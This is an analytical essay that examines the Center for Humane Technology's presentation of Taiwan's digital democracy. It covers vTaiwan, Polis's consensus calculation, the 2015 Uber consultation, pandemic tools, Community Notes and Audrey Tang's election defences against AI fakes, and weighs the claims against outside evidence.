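# The Center for Humane Technology and Taiwan's digital democracy

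## The Center, Audrey Tang and how Polis finds agreement

The Center for Humane Technology is an American nonprofit that campaigns to change how technology companies design their products. Its founders include Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and Aza Raskin, an interface designer. They became known for arguing that social media companies profit from attention and so have a commercial reason to keep people outraged and scrolling. They have since made a similar criticism of the companies that build AI. Since 2020 they have also pointed to Taiwan as evidence that technology can help a democracy find agreement. On their podcast, Harris introduced Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, as the best living example of how to upgrade an 18th-century democracy, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript, *Interview with Your Undivided Attention podcast*.

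Tang is a programmer who left school at 14, started companies, contributed to free software in the languages Perl and Haskell, and worked on Apple's voice assistant Siri. She joined Taiwan's cabinet in 2016, at 35, as a minister without a ministry of her own. In 2022 she took charge of the new Ministry of Digital Affairs, and she left the government in 2024. She is now Taiwan's cyber ambassador, according to *doing DOGE right (ft. audrey tang)* by the writer Jasmine Sun. Tang took part in most of the events the Center cites and is also their best-known narrator, so her account needs checking against others.

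### From the Sunflower Movement to vTaiwan

In 2014 President Ma Ying-jeou's government tried to push a trade agreement with China through parliament. Students and activists, who feared that the deal would give China too much leverage over Taiwan's economy, occupied government buildings for more than three weeks and stopped it. *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018), by Chris Horton in MIT Technology Review, describes this Sunflower Movement and what came out of it. Tang and other members of g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of volunteer programmers, helped the protesters with live streaming and their internal network.

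g0v dates from 2012. Tang told EFF, an American digital-rights group, that its founders had lost patience with government budgets published as scanned images, which ordinary citizens could hardly use. They built rival versions of official websites at nearly identical addresses, with the "o" in "gov" changed to a zero, and published the code. Ministries later adopted some of these sites as their own.

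After the occupation, the Ma government, whose approval rating Tang puts at under 10%, looked for a way to talk to the protesters. Around the turn of 2015, Jaclyn Tsai, a minister without portfolio, proposed an online consultation platform at a g0v hackathon, and volunteers there turned the idea into vTaiwan.

A vTaiwan case moves through four stages:

- **Proposal.** A ministry or a citizen brings a problem that needs a rule, and participants gather the facts.
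- **Opinion.** The public comments and votes online, sometimes over several rounds and with different tools. Polis is one of them.
- **Reflection.** Officials, companies, experts and citizens meet, usually on a live broadcast, and respond to what the opinion stage turned up.
- **Legislation.** The government drafts a bill or regulation, or explains why it will not.

According to Participedia, a reference site on public participation, facilitators guide the conversation in a fixed order: facts, feelings, interpretations, then decisions. This order explains why, in the Uber case, the organisers asked everyone to begin each statement with "I feel".

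The government does not have to accept the result. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped to set up vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth". In 2016 about 450 people used vTaiwan to work out rules for selling alcohol online, an issue that merchants and child-safety groups had been stuck on for years. The Ma government sent a draft bill to parliament within weeks. Tsai Ing-wen's new administration then took office and withdrew all pending bills, and the alcohol rules never became law.

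Sources disagree about who runs the process. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that looks after Polis, names a government unit as the operator in *vTaiwan* and describes officials' participation as mandatory. Horton found g0v volunteers in charge in 2018, and vTaiwan's *Where do we go as a society?* (2023) also describes volunteers as the workforce. Horton's account is more credible. The volunteers claim that 80% of their cases led to "decisive government action", but they don't define the phrase. They counted 26 cases in August 2018 and "more than 28" in December 2023, so the work had slowed to very few new cases.

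### How Polis works

A Polis conversation starts with a prompt from the moderator, who can add a few statements so that the first visitors have something to vote on. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. Anyone who finds a view missing can write a new statement for the others to vote on. Polis has no reply button because, according to Tang, trolls lose most of their motivation when people can't reply to each other. Someone who dislikes a statement can instead vote against it or write a better one.

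*Polis*, by the program's developers Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), describes the calculation. The program builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the program fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. If the average is 0.4, everyone who never saw the statement gets 0.4. The program drops participants with fewer than seven votes, a threshold the developers admit is somewhat arbitrary.

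With 98 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 98 dimensions. To draw this on a screen, the program uses principal components analysis, which finds the direction along which participants differ most, then a second direction, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. These are the axes of a map on which people who voted alike appear close together. The filled-in averages pull people with few votes towards the middle, so the program multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number on which that person voted. For someone who voted on 25 out of 100 statements, this doubles the distance.

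The program then divides people into groups with k-means clustering, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until the assignments stop changing. It tries two to five groups and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated ones. The display changes only after a new number has come out best four times in a row. Because the program never tries fewer than two groups, Polis will report at least two even among people who mostly agree.

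*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) raises doubts about two of these steps. Principal components analysis was not designed for the yes-or-no data Polis collects, and it is not clear that this style of clustering suits a tool for making sense of a debate. Small and colleagues describe a third step, their own handling of missing votes, as "somewhat ad hoc".

The groups matter because the consensus score depends on them. For every group, the program estimates the probability that a member agrees with a statement:

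(1 + agreements in the group) / (2 + votes in the group)

It then multiplies all the groups' estimates together. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted and keep it from reaching 0 or 1 after only two or three votes.

Suppose group A casts 100 votes on each of two statements and group B casts 20.

| | Group A | Group B | Agreement overall | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
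| Statement 1 | 90 agree: 91/102 = 0.892 | 5 agree: 6/22 = 0.273 | 95 of 120 = 79% | 0.243 |
| Statement 2 | 70 agree: 71/102 = 0.696 | 14 agree: 15/22 = 0.682 | 84 of 120 = 70% | 0.475 |

A majority count puts statement 1 first because every vote weighs the same, so group A, with five times as many votes, largely decides the result. The consensus score puts statement 2 first by a wide margin, because each group contributes one factor whatever its size, and the product of these factors can't exceed the smallest one. Even if all 100 voters in group A had backed statement 1, its score would have stayed at about 0.27. Small and colleagues present this as protection against the tyranny of the majority. Bridging means giving prominence to statements that score well by this measure instead of those that draw the most reaction.

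This protection makes the ranking depend on where the program draws the boundaries between groups. If it had treated the same 120 voters as one group, statement 1 would have won by 0.79 to 0.70. Scores also depend on the number of groups. A statement that 70% of every group supports scores about 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five. Scores can therefore be compared within one conversation at one moment, but hardly at all between conversations.

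A high score does not make a statement true. The software does not process language, so it cannot distinguish a popular falsehood from a popular fact. The score also does not measure importance. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) separates approval from salience, meaning how much an issue matters to the discussion, and warns that widely approved statements may be less relevant. Small and colleagues had already planned to add an "important to me" button.

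The most awkward gap for lawmaking is a lack of precision. Two camps can agree on a statement because each interprets it differently. In the Uber consultation, both camps wanted fair regulation but disagreed about whether Uber was already sufficiently regulated.

### The Uber consultation of 2015

Uber had come to Taiwan about two years earlier. According to Tang, taxi companies tolerated it while it charged more than they did. Then it introduced UberX, which let drivers without professional licences use their own cars and charge less than taxis, and taxi drivers surrounded the transport ministry. Tang said vTaiwan's usual procedure did not work here because its legitimacy depended on all the domestic stakeholders turning up and agreeing to a working group. The volunteers tried Polis instead, in its first large test in national policymaking.

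Voting ran from mid-July to mid-August. The organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers and bought Facebook advertisements to reach both sexes and different regions. People still chose whether to take part, and the organisers did not claim otherwise. In instructions preserved in *UberX 自用車載客* ("UberX: carrying passengers in private cars"), they said the system was for finding diverse groups and shared opinions, not for counting heads.

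Published totals vary. Shareable, an online magazine, reports 3,000 participants. *Sorting a Public?*, by David Moats and Tseng, uses the vote data and reports 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes, or about 27 votes per participant. Small and colleagues report close to 2,000 people, with 1,238 of them and 98 statements left in the analysis after moderation and the seven-vote rule.

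The program found four groups on the first day, three on the second and two by the third, one broadly for Uber and the other against. Horton reports that the anti-Uber group was at first about twice as large. Moats and Tseng found that the pro-Uber group appeared to be larger by the end, so the winner of a head count would have depended on the day. The division between the two groups accounted for 22% of the variation in votes. The second axis, roughly people's attitude to regulation, accounted for another 6.2%, so the map doesn't show more than 70% of the variation.

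Several statements nonetheless won support across the whole conversation. The figures here come from Uber's own analysis of the results, written for the next stage of the process.

| Statement (shortened) | Voters | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Government should meet Uber's challenge by improving taxi supervision, so that taxis offer the same quality | 233 | 95% |
| Safety comes first, with checks on drivers and protection for passengers | 471 | 94% |
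| UberX cars should carry passenger liability insurance | 555 | 92% |
| Laws should keep up with a technological age | 396 | 91% |
| Government should set fair transport rules and not protect vested interests | 429 | 86% |

The agreement is real, but fewer than a third of the participants voted on any one of these statements. The 95% agreement on the most celebrated statement is based on votes from 233 people. Polis also found no consensus on the question the government had to answer, which was whether UberX's existing safeguards were enough to let it operate. Uber's analysts published figures showing that 81% of those who had used Uber agreed that they were, compared with 34% of those who had not.

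Moats and Tseng's deeper objection is to the division into two camps. The prompt asked whether UberX needed to obey the same laws as taxi and car-rental companies, which encouraged yes-or-no answers. The moderator wrote the first ten statements and later deleted or reworded many others. Plenty of "anti-Uber" participants liked the service and its flexible jobs, while many "pro-Uber" participants wanted insurance and compliance with local rules. The split into two groups appeared slightly before the statements became arguments for and against Uber, so the display may have hardened a division it was supposed to help bridge. Moats and Tseng cannot prove this, and their map uses only the votes in favour, which makes the camps look closer than they were. Still, their reading of the statements gives good reason to treat the two camps as a simplification.

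On 27 August the parties met in person. The transcript (archive.tw, 2015) shows a civil but unresolved argument. The facilitator who presented the Polis results said that some of the six joint recommendations contradicted one another. The transport ministry's representative said that Uber was running a transport business because it set the prices, trained the drivers and dispatched the cars. He described UberX as a high-grade version of the unlicensed taxis that Taiwan already had. He added that taxi drivers were a low-income group in a market with too many taxis.

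Uber's managers answered that the company was a matchmaker for people with idle cars, and that a rental-car licence required NT$5 million in capital and ten new vehicles. When a critic asked which insurer provided the NT$20 million of cover in their presentation, nobody from Uber could name one. The facilitator said the process was still at "stage zero", and the evening ended with a promise of at least 30 more days of online discussion.

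### What happened to Uber

"We took those bridging items and made them law," Tang told Sun, and that resolved the dispute. Tang says Uber now operates as a registered taxi fleet that never undercuts the meter. In exchange, taxis no longer have to be yellow and may charge more at busy times. Rural co-operatives can also use the law to take elderly people to hospital. Tang calls this "a positive-sum situation" and says Uber changed because social norms required it, "not because we forced them to".

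News reports from those years describe the government putting considerable pressure on Uber. In August 2016, a year after the meeting, the government said it might order Uber out of the country, Michelle Toh (2016) reported with Reuters in *Taiwan Says It May Order Uber to Exit the Market*. By February 2017 the company had run up more than $10 million in fines, according to Fortune's *Uber Will Suspend Service in Taiwan* (2017). The government had also raised the maximum fine to NT$25 million, then about $804,000, and drivers circled the ministry in protest, AFP reported in The Express Tribune's *Taiwan Uber drivers protest fine hike as app halts service* (2017).

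Uber suspended its service on 10 February. Its managers complained that the government had "moved further and further away from embracing innovation". FPRI's *Uber's Taiwan Trauma* (2017) explains that the ministry saw the problem as Uber's refusal to admit what business it was in or follow the rules for it. Uber resumed service in April, using drivers from rental-car companies, after what it called "constructive talks".

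That arrangement did not last either. In 2019 the ministry proposed a new rule, 103-1, against the rental-car model. In *Service Continues*, Uber complained that the ministry had excluded drivers, rental firms, consumers and platforms from the consultation. This complaint conflicts with the case's reputation as a model of participation, though Uber was an interested party. After months of talks, Uber agreed to serve licensed fleets under the government's Multi Purpose Taxi scheme, and noted that this was the second time it had changed its operating model under official guidance.

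Independent writers credit the consultation with some influence. Horton reports that Tang took the shared statements into talks with Uber, the taxi drivers and experts, and that the new regulations reflected those statements. Moats and Tseng accept, despite their criticism, that the ministry revised several clauses as a result.

But the final settlement also gave the other side roughly what it had asked for at the start. At the August 2015 meeting, the chairman of the Taipei taxi association offered to supply Uber with vehicles if it would work through licensed taxis, the ministry mentioned plans for high-grade taxis, and the largest fleet asked for freedom to charge more for better service. Polis probably helped settle the content of the rules, especially on insurance and on raising the quality of ordinary taxis. Fines and the threat of expulsion better explain why Uber obeyed them.

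### Join

The government's own participation site, Join, had a different origin. A national conference on trade and the economy in July 2014 recommended a central platform modelled on the White House's petition site, according to OCF's *Howard's Slide Text in SoCP*. Anyone can start a petition on Join. Once it has 5,000 signatures, the responsible agency must explain point by point why it accepts or rejects the proposal, a guarantee that vTaiwan's participants don't have.

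Career civil servants run Join, while volunteers run vTaiwan. Join's users are older and less comfortable with technology than vTaiwan's. By 2018, nearly five million of Taiwan's 23 million people were on Join, compared with 200,000 who had ever taken part in a vTaiwan discussion. Join also covers subjects outside the digital economy, such as a hospital for the far south or fishing in a marine park.

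Join mostly lacks deliberation. Supporters and opponents of a petition post arguments in two columns, and other users vote them up or down, again without replies. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, found little in-depth interaction and considered the signature threshold low. A comparable Latvian site requires 10,000 signatures.

Officials can add Polis to a petition, as they did with one that demanded caning for drunk drivers, sex offenders and child abusers. More than 10,000 people voted. At first they split into three groups, one for caning, one against it and one that thought it too mild. The statements they eventually agreed on were about prevention rather than caning. Proposals under consideration in 2018 included alcohol locks and confiscating drunk drivers' cars.

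## 2020 to 2022: Taiwan as an alternative to engagement-driven social media

The Center introduced its podcast audience to Taiwan on 23 July 2020, when Tang first appeared on "Your Undivided Attention". In the episode summary, *Digital Democracy is Within Reach with Audrey Tang* (2020), the Center asked listeners to imagine a country where every vote is transparent and recordings of all conversations between lawmakers and lobbyists go public immediately. In this imagined country, officials answer conspiracy theories within two hours, using humorous videos. People who vent their anger about local politics are invited to help solve the problem, sometimes in a face-to-face workshop. The Center called this vision ambitious and optimistic, and said Tang had been working on all of it for six years.

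Parts of this description go beyond what Taiwan had done. Tang's office published transcripts of her own meetings and interviews, usually after giving the participants ten working days to correct them. She was a minister, so her practice did not bind members of parliament or their lobbyists.

The account of officials inviting angry citizens to take part is better supported. In May 2017 a designer complained on Join that the government's tax-filing software was explosively hard to use. Civil servants invited him and other critics to workshops, and the finance ministry released a redesigned version for Mac users the following year.

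The Center repeated the episode on 24 March 2022 as *Digital Democracy is Within Reach with Audrey Tang (Rerun)*. In the previous episode, the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin discussed social media as a decentralised weapon, and the show notes listed the Tang interview as recommended further listening.

### The argument about incentives

In December 2020, Harris explained why Taiwan mattered to him in *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (2020), a long interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He argued that platforms profit from attention, so their software promotes the posts that hold people's attention, and hostile posts do this well. Each political camp therefore sees a feed full of the other side's worst behaviour and concludes that its opponents deserve no sympathy.

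Harris imagined that half of all users became far more compassionate and stopped posting inflammatory things. The other half would still post them, the platform would still reward those posts, and everyone else would still get a false impression of the other side. On this account, the problem is the rule that decides which posts spread, so appeals to good manners will not fix it. Polis rewards statements that win approval in every opinion group, which gives writers a reason to choose words their opponents can accept.

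The first half of the argument has fairly good support. Harris cited a finding that each word of negative moral and emotional language raised a tweet's retweet rate by about 17%. *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) put the average at about 20% per moral-emotional word across three contentious topics. This is a correlation, as Harris partly acknowledged when he called the study retrospective. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing the platform itself by comparing the posts Twitter's algorithm chose for users with the latest posts from the accounts they followed. The posts the algorithm chose contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts among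 them.

The evidence that hostile feeds make people hostile is weaker. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 American election. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their polarisation did not measurably change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a seven-week experiment with about 5,000 American users. Switching on the algorithmic feed moved some political opinions to the right but had no clear effect on how people felt about the opposing party. Neither experiment can rule out the kind of effects Harris had in mind, which build up over a decade or across a whole society.

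Wiblin also objected that Australians use the same platforms as Americans but did not seem to him much angrier than they had been 10 or 15 years earlier. Harris replied that the platforms amplify whatever division a country already has, so a country with less of it, or with more than two parties, takes longer to reach American levels. This reply also limits what can be concluded from Taiwan. Taiwanese people are heavy users of Facebook, YouTube and the messaging service LINE. They used Polis and Join in addition to these platforms, so Taiwan never tested the effect of replacing engagement-driven media.

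Harris brought up Tang when Wiblin asked for changes that would help users or politics without costing the companies money. He called Taiwan's digital democracy "the best working example that I know of" and praised its "really fast 24-hour cycles", which he said gave people a real sense that the government was listening. But neither Join nor vTaiwan has to make a profit, so an advertising company can't infer anything about its own revenue from their survival. The 24-hour cycle also poorly describes the policy consultations, since voting in the Uber case alone took about a month. It fits the government's daily pandemic press conferences much better.

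Tang's position depends less on reforming the platforms. In her interview with 80,000 Hours in early 2022, she compared Facebook to a nightclub, where people have to shout over the music and the owner sells addictive drinks. A town can have nightclubs, but it would be odd to hold its public meetings in one. Her remedy is to build the digital equivalent of a town hall. Harris also wanted to change the existing platforms, and his proposals to Wiblin included subscriptions, limits on mass sharing and a legal duty for platforms to put society's interests first.

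### Humour and the pandemic tools

Taiwan's government called its approach to false stories "humour over rumour". Tang said in January 2020 that humour and outrage are two outlets for the same anger, and that a person who has laughed at a subject finds it hard to be outraged by it. Her standard example is a rumour that the state would fine people NT$1 million for perming their hair several times in a week. Premier Su Tseng-chang replied with a picture of himself as a young man with a full head of hair, and text explaining that the real change was to the labelling of hair products. He added a current picture of himself, bald, as a warning of what too many perms might do.

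The method became famous in early 2020, when a rumour that mask factories were using up the raw material for toilet paper set off panic buying. Su published a cartoon of himself from behind, wiggling his bottom, with the message that everyone has only one. A table beside it showed that masks and toilet paper were made of different materials from different places. The health ministry used a Shiba Inu as its "spokesdog" and published pictures that gave distancing rules in dog-lengths. In a briefing reproduced by Coconote, Tang gave the rules as two dog-lengths apart outdoors and three indoors.

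In that briefing Tang compared the jokes to a vaccine, arguing that people who have seen the funny correction pass the rumour on less often, and that the rumour dies out once each believer convinces fewer than one other person. Researchers could test this by comparing how far similar rumours travelled with and without a joke, or among people who had and had not seen one. A joke's popularity alone does not show that it slowed a rumour. The toilet-paper panic ended soon after Su's cartoon, but shops were also restocking their shelves, so the timing does not show whether the cartoon helped end it.

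In a September 2020 interview on archive.tw, Tang also summed up the government's approach as no takedowns and no lockdown, and attributed it to Taiwan's memory of martial law, which lasted until 1987. That summary omits the state's power to prosecute people for posts it left online. A special pandemic law passed in February 2020 allowed up to three years in prison or a fine of NT$3 million for spreading false information about the epidemic that harmed the public or other people.

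The simplest and best-supported of the digital tools tracked mask supplies. When the government began rationing masks through pharmacies in February 2020, it published each pharmacy's stock as open data, updated at least every few minutes. Volunteers, many of them from g0v, built maps and chatbots that showed people which pharmacies still had masks. Buyers could compare the published stock with what they found at the pharmacy and report errors. The government later let people order masks online and collect them at convenience stores.

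Other tools relied on compulsion. Tang said in PDIS's *Interview with Trisha de Borchgrave* (2020) that Taiwan had no contact-tracing app in May 2020 but did have a "digital fence". Phone companies used nearby masts to locate the phones of people in quarantine, and the authorities received an alert if a phone left the area or went dead.

Harris told Wiblin that Taiwan had one of the best responses to COVID. He was right about the results, as Taiwan recorded only seven deaths from the disease by the end of 2020. Officials had rebuilt their epidemic controls after SARS in 2003. They began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, closed the borders to most foreigners in March 2020 and enforced strict quarantine. Those measures, more than the participatory tools, kept the virus out. The mask maps and the spokesdog mainly helped people live with the rules.

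### Community Notes: bridging on a large platform

The best evidence on whether bridging works at scale comes from the United States. In January 2021 Twitter, now X, began a trial of Birdwatch, which it later renamed Community Notes. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful or not. X shows a note to the public only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

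Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), who worked on the system at Twitter, describe the method in *Birdwatch*. The program predicts each rating from four quantities:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + (fᵤ × fₙ)

Here μ is the average level of all ratings, and iᵤ is how generous the rater is. The product fᵤ × fₙ measures how well the note's slant matches the rater's. The term iₙ is the note's helpfulness after the program accounts for slant. In the basic version, a note needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 to appear.

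Suppose 80 contributors lean right (f = +1), 20 lean left (f = −1), and μ + iᵤ = 0.3 for all of them. Suppose also that a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0.

| | Right-leaning raters | Left-leaning raters | Helpful overall | Slant fₙ | Helpfulness iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Note 2 | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

Both notes have the same share of helpful ratings, but only note 2 appears. The example leaves out a penalty on large values. In practice, this penalty makes it harder for a note with few ratings to qualify.

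Community Notes and Polis both start from an incomplete table of votes, infer from it who tends to vote alike, and favour items approved by people who usually vote differently. Polis sorts people into groups within one conversation, while Community Notes places every rater on a continuous line, learned from ratings on thousands of unrelated posts. Community Notes contributors, unlike Polis participants, must earn the right to write by rating other people's notes well, and most users never see a note that lacks this broad approval. Since 2025, X has also let AI programs write notes, although human raters still decide which ones appear.

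Another difference is that Polis participants say what they want, while Community Notes raters judge whether a factual correction is useful. Community Notes also does not change the order of the feed. X still ranks posts largely by predicted engagement and attaches a note to a few of them afterwards.

Notes do slow a post's spread once they appear. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed about 40,000 posts for which someone had proposed a note, and compared each post that received one with similar posts that did not. After a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46% and likes by about 44%. Over a post's whole life, though, reposts fell by only a little over 11%. Dividing 11 by 46 suggests that roughly three quarters of the reposts had happened before the note appeared. The comparison is careful but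 observational, because X does not assign notes at random.

Waiting for agreement delays some notes and keeps others from being published. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found in 2025 that more than 90% of the roughly 1.7 million notes it examined never reached the public. Some were bad or unnecessary. Others were probably accurate corrections of claims on which the two camps would not agree, and a divided public most needs help with those claims. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that the system's expansion had reduced engagement with misleading posts overall, and attributed this to the system's slowness.

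*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested changes to the feed itself, which is closer to what Harris proposed. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 American volunteers on X used a browser extension for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them down or up the feed. People who saw fewer of these posts felt more than two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more became colder by a similar amount. The researchers compare this to about three years of change in the American population.

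This result is the best support so far for the Center's argument, because the experimenters changed the ranking directly and feelings moved in both directions. The change was small and measured over a short period, among volunteers who used X on a computer. The extension also ranked hostile posts lower without ranking posts that showed agreement higher, so a feed that ranks posts by cross-party approval could do better or worse.

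### From 9% to 70%

Graham's *Audrey Tang Wants You to Sleep More, Steer the Machine* credits Tang with helping to raise trust in Taiwan's government from single digits to 70%. When Tang appeared on the podcast "How to Save Democracy" in November 2025, a host said trust had risen from 9% to more than 70%.

Both ends of the range match polls about presidents. In September 2013 a survey by the broadcaster ERA News found that 9.2% of respondents were satisfied with President Ma. In May 2020 the Taiwanese Public Opinion Foundation reported a poll in which about 71% approved of President Tsai's performance. Resilience's show notes for a 2025 interview with Tang also label the subject "Taiwan government approval rating". Approval of a leader differs from trust in government, since a voter can dislike the president but still trust the tax office.

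The years in between do more damage to the claim than the choice of word.

| When | President | Approval | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2013 | Ma | 9% | Before the Sunflower Movement, in a feud within his party |
| Mid-2016 | Tsai | About 70% | Just inaugurated |
| December 2018 | Tsai | About 24% | After heavy losses in local elections |
| May 2020 | Tsai | About 71% | Early success against COVID |

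The comparison is rough because the first figure comes from a different pollster than the last three, which are the foundation's. Approval reached about 70% as soon as voters had a new president, before Tang had joined the cabinet. It then fell by about 45 points in two and a half years, while vTaiwan and Join were both running and Tang was a minister. This fall would be hard to explain if digital participation were the main cause of the rise.

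The recovery also has better-known causes. Tsai gained support in 2019 as she stood up to Beijing and Taiwanese voters watched the crackdown on protesters in Hong Kong, and she won re-election by a wide margin in January 2020. The pandemic then raised her ratings further, as it did for leaders in Germany, New Zealand and elsewhere who had no equivalent of vTaiwan. The mask maps may have contributed to that increase by letting people see the government's competence. But vTaiwan's participants made up less than 1% of the population in 2018, too few to have moved a national poll by 60 points.

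## 2023 to 2024: Taiwan as a plan for protecting democracies from AI

In March 2023 Harris and Raskin warned in a talk called "The AI Dilemma" that companies were releasing powerful AI faster than society could adapt. That August they spoke to Tang as part of a round of interviews about how the AI race might end. In the transcript, *Conversation with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin* (Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs), Raskin says he wants to explain to a wide audience how the United States could follow Taiwan in building a 21st-century democracy. Harris and Raskin recorded a podcast with Tang on 24 January 2024, eleven days after Taiwan's presidential election.

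The Center for Humane Technology's *Future-proofing Democracy In the Age of AI with Audrey Tang* (2024) came out on 29 February and lasts 35 minutes. The recording session was much longer, as Harris had planned an hour and offered at least another half-hour when that ran out. The Center's summary of the episode mentions healthy information, cyberattacks and deepfakes, but not the criticism of vTaiwan or the argument about open AI models. The Ministry of Digital Affairs published the full recording, which includes both, along with sceptical questions from the producer, Sasha Fegan.

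### Windows 95 and the upgrade plan

Harris compared today's democracies to computers running Windows 95, which worked well for years until someone released a hacking tool that made every machine vulnerable. He said AI is that tool for democracies because it can produce misinformation and find loopholes in laws and security holes in software. He called Tang's work the upgrade and hoped people in every democracy would share the episode as a list of things to do.

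Tang described a narrower danger. In August 2023 she said she worried less about superintelligence than about a mass of people with modest skills and partly automated tools all doing harm at once. She said institutions already guarded against the threats they could name, but none was prepared for harm from so many people.

Her example was the August 2022 visit of Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. Attackers flooded government websites with requests so that real visitors could not get through. Tang put the volume at 23 times the previous peak. The attackers also put hostile messages on screens at a railway station and in convenience stores. A rumour spread that they had taken over the railway, and journalists who tried to check it found the official sites slow to respond.

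The government then switched to static web pages, which servers can deliver with little work, and spread copies across many computers. It also blocked forms submitted from abroad. Tang recommended buying each layer of defence from a different supplier and assuming that attackers have already broken through one. Harris objected that nobody could repair every hospital and water system in time, and Tang agreed that old systems were exposed.

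Raskin called the general problem "institutional overwhelm". In his argument, the plan is urgent because countries can slow the AI race only through laws and international agreements, which depend on working courts and on governments that citizens accept as legitimate. If AI wrecks those first, nobody will have the authority to restrain it, which he called "a kind of checkmate".

The argument depends on a healthier democracy choosing to slow the race. Taiwan is a good place to test this because, by the Center's figure, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes 90% of the chips used to train AI. Fegan asked whether Tang would advocate withdrawing TSMC from the market if AI was heading somewhere bad for humanity. Tang talked instead about Taiwan's new AI testing centre, legal liability for specific harms, and agreements like the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-damaging chemicals. She would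 discuss "more drastic measures" only if these failed. Fegan said this did and did not answer her question.

Taiwan's economy and its ties with the United States depend on those chips, and better public consultation would not change that. Legitimacy may be necessary for slowing the race, but nothing in Taiwan's example suggests that it is enough.

Raskin also thought American democracy needed repair with or without AI. He said *Testing Theories of American Politics*, a study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page that the Center for Humane Technology recommended alongside the episode, found no correlation between what average citizens want and what becomes policy. The study's narrower finding was that average citizens' preferences have almost no effect of their own once it accounts for what wealthy people and interest groups want. Since ordinary and wealthy Americans agree on most questions,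 ordinary people still often get the policies they favour.

### Four defences for an election

Tang's first defence was prebunking. In 2022 she filmed herself being deepfaked to show how easily anyone with a laptop could do it. Her ministry spent two years repeating that a video is not trustworthy just because it shows a familiar face. She said the deepfakes that appeared during the 2024 campaign had little effect because people had already built up "antibodies".

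Raskin pointed out that people who have no way to verify a video can only doubt everything. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) support his concern with a reanalysis of experiments on a related method, games that teach players how fake news works. Players became more likely to call any headline false, but no better at telling false headlines from true ones.

Tang distinguished three ways to judge a message: by its content, by the behaviour of the accounts spreading it, and by who sent it. Because AI can now fake the content convincingly, she wanted people to check the sender. She said that from the start of 2024 all government text messages would come from the number 111, which people could tell apart from an ordinary ten-digit Taiwanese number.

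This should help against fraudsters who pose as a ministry or a water company. But Tang's claim that nobody can forge the number is too strong, because criminals with a portable fake phone mast can send nearby phones texts that appear to come from any number. A trusted government number also can't authenticate a candidate's speech or a leaked recording, the obvious subjects for an election deepfake.

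Cofacts, a volunteer fact-checking project from the g0v community, deals with rumours in private chats. Users forward suspicious messages to a chatbot or invite it into their group. Their reports show which messages are spreading, and volunteers write replies that other users can see. According to Tang, the volunteers had also trained a language model on their past work so that it could comment on a new rumour before anyone had looked at it. The model is faster but somewhat less reliable, since a new rumour may depend on facts that no earlier answer contains.

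The last defence, a public count of paper ballots, was much older than AI. At each polling station in Taiwan, a counter holds up every ballot for the public to see. Tang said YouTubers from all three main parties filmed the count in practically every station, and that the result was still ready in about four hours. An allegation of fraud at a particular station could be checked against three recordings made by rival parties. Tang said this had "entirely pre-bunked" the fraud deepfakes that appeared after the vote.

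Outside evidence gives more support to Tang's claim that AI fakes had little effect on Taiwan's election than to her claim that prebunking was the reason. In April 2024 Microsoft reported that a group linked to the Chinese state had posted fake audio, probably made with AI, in which the businessman Terry Gou endorsed another candidate. Gou had already left the race, and YouTube removed the audio before many people heard it. Microsoft judged that such material had so far done little to sway audiences. But the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, also found that AI fakes had no meaningful effect on the 2024 British, French and European elections. Voters there had not been through Tang's two-year campaign, so the lack of effect in Taiwan does not show that prebunking worked.

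The evidence for the public count is better. The Associated Press reported in January 2024 that an edited clip of an election worker recording a vote for the wrong candidate had circulated as proof of fraud. People at the polling station had noticed the mistake, and staff had corrected it on the spot. The case shows a weakness in Tang's account, since filming the count also supplies footage for misleading clips. It also shows the system working, because witnesses caught the error and fact-checkers could establish what had happened.

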